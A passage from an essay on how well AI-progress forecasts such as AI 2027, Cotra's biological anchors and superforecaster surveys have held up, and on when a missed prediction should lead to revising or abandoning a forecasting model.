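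The blog Second Thoughts pointed to the group's much worse score of 17% for how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research, which the blog considered the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the group had overestimated the speedup at the time of publication, so the scenario started too high. By the group's current estimates, the speedup has grown about as fast as in the scenario, but at the end of 2025 it had only reached the level at which the scenario began. The 17% therefore reflects an error about the starting point rather than progress at one-sixth of the predicted speed.

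Outsiders got different results for the same few months. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the August predictions were coming true in late September, late by "weeks, not months". A reader pointed out that the scenario was only about four months old in August, so even a one-month delay meant that progress was 20–25% slower than predicted. Other estimates in the discussion ranged from 33% to over 60% slower.

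They also disagreed about which scores to count. The post used SWE-bench results in which an AI makes many attempts in parallel and submits the best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% this way, but one reader doubted that such results should count. For computer use, the scenario had named a test called OSWorld, but by autumn 2025 companies were reporting results on a corrected version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on the corrected version, close to the predicted 65%, while the reader estimated that the best AI would score about 56% on the original. A resolution criterion naming the version of each test and the number of attempts would have prevented most of this argument.

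The rise to 70–90% in August 2026 is also hard to interpret, because the AI Futures Project changed the set of predictions. Removing the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, probably raised the score, while removing the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace, probably lowered it. Some of the rise was real, since Lifland reported that valuations had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to roughly on trend within a few months.

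The largest numerical miss in August was public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds, which had not risen at all in the survey the group used. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group thinks it would have heard if that had happened. The scenario was more accurate about China's best AIs, which it put about six months behind the American ones, when the actual gap was about seven.

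### Using the score to move the date

The AI Futures Project uses the multiplier to revise its forecast. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That period runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and allowing for that moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

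In August, Kokotajlo calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if AI continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. The three versions of the group's model gave similar dates. He therefore became slightly more confident in the model's forecast and moved his own one month earlier.

There is a good case for rescaling a scenario that is too fast instead of discarding it, since it may still have events in the right order. Lifland says that AI 2027 was faster than the team's median forecast from the start. One reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* explained that a scenario tends to run early if its writers choose the most likely time for each step, because some steps will be a little quicker in reality but others can be much slower.

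Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would still be faster than the original timelines model's median forecast. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, nine months before the model's median of December 2028. A pace of 52% would have been enough to match that median.

Rescaling is a poor test of the scenario because it works for any score. If AI had moved at 30% of the scenario's pace, the same division would have put full coding automation in early 2031, and the scenario would again have been delayed rather than rejected. The group allows for reality "veering off in a different direction entirely" but never says what would count as that. Someone could argue that China's failure to merge its AI projects already does.

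Rescaling also assumes that the multiplier will stay about the same. In the scenario, people do most of the AI research in 2025 and 2026, and AIs take over in 2027. A commenter on Second Thoughts called these two separate stories and objected that success in the first does not imply the second. If AIs are poor at choosing which experiments to run, progress could stay at 75% of the scenario's pace through 2026 and then fall far behind.

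The agreement among Kokotajlo's methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three versions of the model. The AI Futures Project says its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

In February the group listed the values it would watch for at the end of 2026. One was an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, from the same typical run of the April 2025 model. In October, Todd judged that a forecast of 6 hours for the end of the year was on track (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). If so, the time horizon will finish more than four doublings short, or about 17 months of progress at one doubling every four months. But Todd notes that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion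 a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company in that month. The group had set no failure level for either quantity, and guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Scorecards with words instead of numbers

An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from AI 2027. In a 2026 count, 14 were confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The person who runs it reports that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the 22 that were emerging or not yet testable would raise this to 87%. Predictions about capabilities tended to run behind schedule, and those about security ahead of it. In the scenario, AIs become dangerously good at hacking in early 2027, but Anthropic reported about a year earlier that one of its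 AIs had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

*Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argued that AI could match human researchers by 2027. A scorecard two years later rated three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as still open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. They were instead three to six months behind the best proprietary models. The grader read the prediction as a careful reader in 2024 would have. It was correct on a narrower reading, that the very best models would stay proprietary.

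Unlike the AI 2027 gradings, this scorecard includes conditions for reversing its verdicts. The grader will reopen the question of open models if they fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. Readers can check whether the grader follows this rule. But the rule is for changing a grade, and nobody set a rule for the original predictions in 2024.

The annual State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record. Each edition ends with around ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its team grades a year later. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. Partial credit made the most difference for the 2025 predictions, which scored 20% without it and 45% with it.

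The team did best on companies and products (75% with half credit, for predictions up to 2024) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each). Its misses were mostly about timing. For example, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened later. The team grades itself, but publishes a justification for every verdict. A bigger limitation is that the team gave no probabilities, so it is hard to judge whether a 57% success rate is good. That rate would be impressive if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance.

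### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, chose five kinds of task and named two achievements for each, one she thought AIs had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance. Her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), gives the status of these achievements on 13 August.

| Kind of task | 80% prediction | 20% prediction |
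|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old: **done** | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: **not done** |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: **unclear** | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: **far off** |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph: **close** | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass as a festival entry: **not done** |
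| Designing games | Make a decent two-hour story game: **probably done** | Make an excellent ten-hour one: **not done** |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: **done** | Write a paper fit for a top journal: **ambiguous** |

AIs had made real mathematical discoveries by August, but some people doubted the AIs could explain the work well enough to write the paper. Cotra decided they had beaten the prediction in spirit, because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. She delegated much of the grading to two AIs, which disagreed about the birthday party. One judged that the party had probably happened without anybody documenting it.

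Cotra concluded that AIs were reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of predictions that had come true doesn't show this by itself. If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten predictions would come true by December, and anything from three to seven would be unsurprising even if the ten were independent. Between two and four had come true by August, which is about what one would expect at that point in the year. Her conclusion depends more on how early AIs made the predicted progress in mathematics.

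Unlike the AI Futures Project with its multiplier, she doesn't think she should automatically raise her probabilities for much bigger events, such as AI taking over AI research, when small milestones come early. The tasks she had picked were easy to specify, and AIs tend to do better on such tasks. The same objection applies to AI 2027, since test scores and revenue are much easier to grade than the quality of an AI's research judgement.

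### Forecasters without an explicit model

In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The forecasters also underestimated scores on the tests of general knowledge and video recognition, but slightly overestimated how well AIs would resist deliberately misleading images.

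The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the question would have resolved at about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, a single closing date can therefore determine whether forecasters seem to have overestimated or underestimated it. In this case it is fairer to say they underestimated it, because the jump came years earlier than most of them thought likely.

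Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year, and the actual scores fell near the middle of his ranges (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). He then graded his reasoning. The MATH score had risen by 18 points, partly for reasons he had listed, but he had forgotten that bigger models usually train on more data. Few other graders have checked their reasoning as well as their numbers. This check is especially useful for an explicit model, which can produce the right number through two errors that cancel out.

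The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a larger tournament from 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same people overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

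Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot but still did not beat the trend rule. This was partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, assuming that a trend will continue is a hard baseline to beat, and the AI Futures Project's gradings do not compare AI 2027 with such a baseline.

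A survey at the start of 2025 asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
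| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey respondents predicted progress well on two tests, underestimated it on two and overestimated it on one. They underestimated revenue by about half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting value. AI 2027's revenue forecast for 2025 was much closer, but it came later in the year. The respondents and AI 2027 both overestimated SWE-bench scores and the growth in public concern about AI.

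### Too slow on some things, too fast on others

Later forecasts of AI abilities have also mostly been too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours. METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

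Todd found the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven mathematics problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though validating the result could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

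He blames two habits for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. He also thought of test scores in percentage points. But on many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can rise very quickly.

Forecasters have underestimated some AI trends and overestimated others, so predicting faster progress across the board would be a mistake. Open Philanthropy examined an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that participants had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The testing agency from the earlier examples would have reason to expect higher scores than forecasters usually predict, but an official who applied the same correction to public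 concern about AI would have made the forecast worse.

The choice of predictions also affects which error people notice. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records some of the "loudest" public claims. By September, only one of the five with a result had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon replace radiologists and Elon Musk's claim that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud claims are often extreme, so these five results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

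### Short-term accuracy and long-term claims

People care about these grades mostly because they want to know whom to believe about the next decade, but so far the grades have been little help. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

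One explanation comes from Second Thoughts, which argues that people who expect an explosion in AI abilities and people who expect slower, messier change make much the same predictions until AI is close to matching humans at everything. Lifland disagrees and thinks there will be plenty of evidence before then. But he expects it to need careful interpretation, and worries that people will not change their minds without obvious, conclusive evidence.

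## Why a missed prediction may not condemn the model

A model can be worth keeping even when one of its predictions misses. The measure used to check the prediction may have stopped working, an input may have been wrong, or one parameter may be badly off while the rest of the model is sound. Each of these explanations is also a convenient excuse, so a modeller who offers one needs evidence for it.

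### When the measure gives out

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast she had made only seven weeks earlier. On 14 January, she had predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. The longest at the time was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave slightly under 20 by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This was already half her forecast with ten months of the year left, and Cotra now considered 24 hours implausibly low.

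METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean AI had barely improved since Opus 4.5, while the high end would mean it had already passed the 40 hours that Cotra thought unlikely by December. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the two ends are nearly 15 months of progress apart.

The interval was so wide because AIs could already do most of METR's tasks. The set had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Easy tasks hardly narrow the interval, because in the curve that METR fits, each task adds information about the time horizon in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the AI's chance of success. That is 0.25 for a task the AI solves half the time, but 0.02 for one it solves 98% of the time. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take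 people under four minutes, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Together, those 82 tasks add about as much information as six tasks that the AI solves half the time.

In January, METR (2026) added long tasks to its measure, which cut the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Only weeks later, the upper end for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

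The "bigger boat" post argues that this is easy to fix, since METR has the money to add tasks that take people from 16 hours to five days. But if a day means eight working hours, an AI whose limit starts at 12-hour tasks and doubles every four months will pass five-day tasks in seven months. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubted that her colleagues could make suitable tasks fast enough to keep measuring until the end of the year. She guessed that the true limit would be over 100 hours by then.

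Longer tasks may not be enough, because the time horizon may lose its meaning. In the full post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the one before, but a team can divide up a month's work and finish it sooner. She compares the month's work to a school test with 100 questions, which is really 100 thirty-second tasks. If most long projects are like this, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. Its time horizon would rise sharply even though its ability had hardly changed, so a prediction that is off by a factor of ten at 500 hours might be a smaller mistake than one that is off by a factor of two at 5 hours.

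Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues proposes measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. For METR's existing tasks, the two measures have been almost the same, so past results can't show which is better.

The kind of work matters as much as its length. Cotra thought that AIs could already do some very precisely specified tasks that take people more than 100 hours, such as writing a compiler. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on research tasks inside the company that take people two to four hours, the success rate in October 2026 was still only 46%, up from 23% in March. Cotra's 24 hours referred to software tasks of METR's kind, so OpenAI's figure doesn't count against her, but someone who wanted to call her too optimistic could easily have used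 it to argue that her number was several times too high.

AI 2027 had similar trouble with public attention to AI. When the survey it used showed no increase, the AI Futures Project wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. That may be right, but people who work on AI meet unusually many people who talk about it, so their impression is weaker evidence than the survey. A replacement measure would be more convincing if somebody chose it before looking at its values and used it to regrade every forecast of public attention, including the successful ones.

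Nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up AI research, so graders must estimate it. In August 2026, AI 2027 still scored badly on this speedup, partly because its writers had lowered their estimate of the starting value. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from new evidence that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. AI had improved in between, but not by enough to explain the reversal, so at least one of the two grades was probably far off.

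### When an input is wrong

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction, a physicist also needs *auxiliary assumptions*, for example about the instruments. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all of our knowledge. Suppose a model and its auxiliary assumptions together imply a result. If that result doesn't happen, at least one of them is false, but we can't deduce which from logic alone.

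Astronomers faced this problem twice with Newton's theory of gravity. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path they had calculated. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that no other planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of where he told them to look. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predicted one, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier made the same kind of repair both times, and only later observations could show that the theory was at fault in the second case.

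Sometimes evaluators can replace a doubtful input with what actually happened and score the model again. Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake, Tristan Abbott and Gavin Schmidt did this in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They took 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. But a climate modeller also has to assume how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit, which physics can't predict. So they calculated, for each projection,

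F<sub>2×</sub> × ΔT / ΔF,

where ΔT is the projected warming, ΔF is the assumed change in the *forcing* (the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system), and F<sub>2×</sub> is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This ratio is the transient climate response that the projection implies. If a modeller assumed 50% too much forcing and projected 50% too much warming, the ratio comes out right. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

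The best-known case is James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, which projected warming about 50% too fast. Much of the error came from assuming too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons. Governments restricted the latter under the Montreal Protocol.

The correction is fair because the evaluators used independent measurements of the forcing and corrected every projection in the same way. A projection that matched the temperature only because two errors cancelled could have failed the second test. But the correction only helps people who wanted to know how the climate responds to a given amount of pollution. An engineer who designed a sea wall for Hansen's published temperatures would still have planned for too much warming.

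People could re-score a model of AI development in the same way by replacing its assumed computing power with the actual figures. There may soon be a reason to, because Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the AI Futures Model, said in August that its input series were rough and dated from December, and that he now expected companies to invest more. However, emissions depend very little on the temperature in the same decade, whereas better AI attracts money that buys more chips, so entering the actual number of chips would also give the model part of the outcome it was supposed to predict.

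### One bad parameter: the biological anchors report

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the best example of a case for keeping a model after its main date has failed. Her model estimated when transformative AI would arrive from when companies could afford the computation to train it. Its median was around 2050, and few forecasters now expect to wait that long. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

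In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs with data that Epoch AI had since collected. Cotra and Davidson had expected *effective computation*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and of the price of computation were quite close, though Cotra and Davidson had not accounted for companies training each AI for longer. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which had grown 3.0-fold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

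To estimate roughly how much each error matters, suppose effective computation has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, a round figure from Astral Codex Ten, and grows at a constant rate.

| Growth per year (computation × algorithms) | Years needed |
|---|---|
| As forecast: 2.8 × 1.3 ≈ 3.6 | 22 |
| Correcting only the computation: 3.6 × 1.3 ≈ 4.7 | 18 |
| Correcting only the algorithms: 2.8 × 3.0 ≈ 8.4 | 13 |
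| Correcting both: about 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting only the estimate for algorithms removes most of the error. Cotra's own dates were later than the first row suggests because growth slowed in her model. The anchors that critics mocked, such as the one based on evolutionary history, mattered much less. Even a training requirement a thousand times too high would add only about five years at the forecast rate of growth. Astral Codex Ten reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

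Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test but not for a transformative AI. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 system was an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

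The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness in advance, arguing that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. He focused mainly on Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation, and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. With a realistic range for algorithmic progress, it would have given early dates a higher probability, and a formal check might have identified this input as the one to research.

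Much of the model's structure has held up. AI has improved mainly because companies used more computation, and researchers have been able to express the gains from better algorithms as a multiple of that computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected the calculation to fail because somebody would discover a different way of building AI, but that had not happened as of early 2026. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, the median moved to 2030.

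That result is less conclusive than the climate re-scoring. Hausfather's team compared the corrected projections with measured temperatures, whereas the 2030 date only matches what many forecasters now believe. If transformative AI arrives much earlier or later, the model's structure may be wrong too. Algorithmic progress was also part of Cotra's forecast, unlike emissions in a climate model. Her forecast therefore still failed, although correcting that part of it gives a good reason to keep using her equations.

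Whether the report was useful depends on the alternative. Anyone who relied on its median to plan a career or a law was probably misled by about twenty years. But many people who dismissed the model had no better date and assumed that nothing unusual would happen soon, which was a larger error in the same direction. The report was most useful to people who wanted to know what to watch, which was spending, chip prices and algorithms. Once they had better data on these, they could correct the date themselves.

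### Repair without end

If modellers may always blame a measure, an input or a parameter for a missed prediction, no result can count against the model. The philosopher Imre Lakatos illustrated this problem in 1970 with an imaginary astronomer who sees a planet stray from its predicted path. The astronomer proposes that a second planet, too small to see, is disturbing the first, and has a bigger telescope built to look for it. When the telescope shows nothing, he proposes that a cloud of dust hides the second planet, and sends up a satellite to find the cloud. When the satellite finds nothing, he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Each step is reasonable, but he never questions the theory of gravity.

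Lakatos therefore thought that philosophers should judge a series of theories instead of one theory at a time. He called such a series a *research programme*. A programme has a *hard core* that its supporters refuse to give up, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions that they change when predictions fail. It is *progressive* if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain failures after the event. Predicting Neptune was a progressive repair, while the prediction of Vulcan was also new but never came true. In 1973 Elie Zahar added that a fact can count as new even if people already knew it, provided that the theorist did not use it to build the theory.

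Paul Feyerabend objected in 1970 that this standard forbids nothing unless it comes with a time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. One of Lakatos's own examples supports this objection. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 contradicted this for a century, until chemists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms that weigh about 35 and 37. Any deadline in the nineteenth century would have ended a programme that was largely right.

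Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they admit its poor record. He wanted a public score, which he thought journals and funders could use to reject such work. Feyerabend answered that if staying is rational, the score is no reason to refuse funding. In 1976 Alan Musgrave proposed that the advice should apply to the scientific community as a whole, which could put most of its resources into progressive programmes while a few people keep working on the others. That seems a good answer, though someone still has to decide how many people should work on the others.

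The objection has less force for people who use forecasts. Feyerabend was asking when scientists should stop looking for the truth, and they have no natural deadline. But a legislature that must choose between two bills in April can stop relying on a model that month without claiming that the model will never recover, and the model's builders can keep working on it.

### From one anchor to three

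The AI Futures Model is a good test of Lakatos's distinction, because its builders changed it twice in 2026. The original version used METR's time horizons to set how capable an Automated Coder must be. In August the AI Futures Project added the two other anchors, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company, and each author chose how to weight the three. The group explained that nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagreed so much about how fast the trend would speed up that their predicted dates differed enormously.

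For the revenue anchor, the builders assume that revenue rises exponentially with an AI's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far risen about tenfold for every 15 points. Each forecaster then guesses the leading company's revenue when it has an Automated Coder. The uplift anchor doesn't require this guess. The builders specify today's uplift and how fast it is growing, and the model calculates the capability at which AIs can do all the coding without people.

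This change can reasonably be called progressive. The group explained its reasons openly and made the change when METR's measure was nearing the end of its useful range, before the old model's predicted date had proved wrong. It kept the old anchor, so people can still check it. The new anchors also yield predictions that the old version didn't. With Kokotajlo's inputs, for example, an uplift of 2 in August 2026 should become 3 by January 2027 and 5 by June.

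There is also a case for calling it degenerating. The group gave the most weight to uplift, although it admits that the time horizon is easier to measure. Estimates of today's uplift run from 1.04 to 4, and some of the highest come from staff surveys. METR's randomised trials would be better evidence, but METR now considers that method unreliable too. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many also now run several AIs at once, which makes the time each task takes hard to interpret. If uplift doesn't reach 3 by January, the builders could decide that it started below 2. An Automated Coder also has to work without human programmers, and one reader objected that AI might be unable to do that however much it speeds them up.

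The three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and the group called this a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. Kokotajlo said that the methods had agreed "independently", since he had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates. METR's tasks, staff surveys and company accounts are separate sources, so a fault in METR's tasks would not affect the revenue figures. The agreement is therefore some evidence that none of the three sources is badly wrong.

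But all three methods also depend on the same person's guesses, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for uplift. More importantly, the anchors only set how far away the Automated Coder is. How fast AI approaches it depends on the rest of the model, which is the same in all three cases. If each anchor puts the Automated Coder 30 points away on the Capabilities Index, all three methods give a wait of two years at 15 points a year, the rate in the August model. If the true rate is 29 points a year, the three methods still agree, but they are all wrong by about a year.

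Something close to this happened within three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed. In a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the rise is from about 15 points a year to about 29 on an index of Anthropic's own. That is 1.9 times the old rate, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. On those figures, AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of

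1 + 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues checked the August model and found that even Kokotajlo's version, which had the fastest progress, implied less than a 4% chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November. They acknowledged that the model had been wrong and listed possible reasons.

Duhem's problem applies to this miss as well. 凤凰网 reports that METR's 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. With AI's share still at 80%, that gives a factor between about 1.1 and 2.5, and 1.1 might not have been a miss. The share is also uncertain, since *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests that Anthropic may have progressed faster because it had more computing power for experiments. If METR's 1.9 is right but AI accounted for only half of the increase, the factor would be 1.45. Outsiders can't settle this,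 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The builders then repaired the model again. They kept its equations and input ranges, but discarded every simulation run that did not match their reading of METR's report. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, when a company would rather keep its AIs than the best human researchers. Discarding runs that don't match the data is a standard way to learn from it, but here the method relies on runs that were very unlikely under the original model. If they were unlikely because the model's equations are wrong, the remaining runs will be wrong too. The builders also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

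The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Lifland's median has moved from about 2030 to that year. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance at somewhat less than 50%. He also thinks forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own progress. If he is right, part of the surprise came from the forecasters' choice of inputs rather than the model's equations.

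The August change seems a reasonable response to a failing measure, but the agreement between the anchors did not justify much extra confidence. On Lakatos's public score, the model has one probable loss, which depends on evidence that most people can't see. The November repair meets his first condition for progress because it produced a bold new prediction. It also largely avoids Feyerabend's objection, because that prediction has a deadline of the end of 2027. The weak point is the group's condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount. The AI Futures Project is calling for such a slowdown, and unless it says beforehand how much slowing would count as substantial, a missed date could lead to the same argument again.
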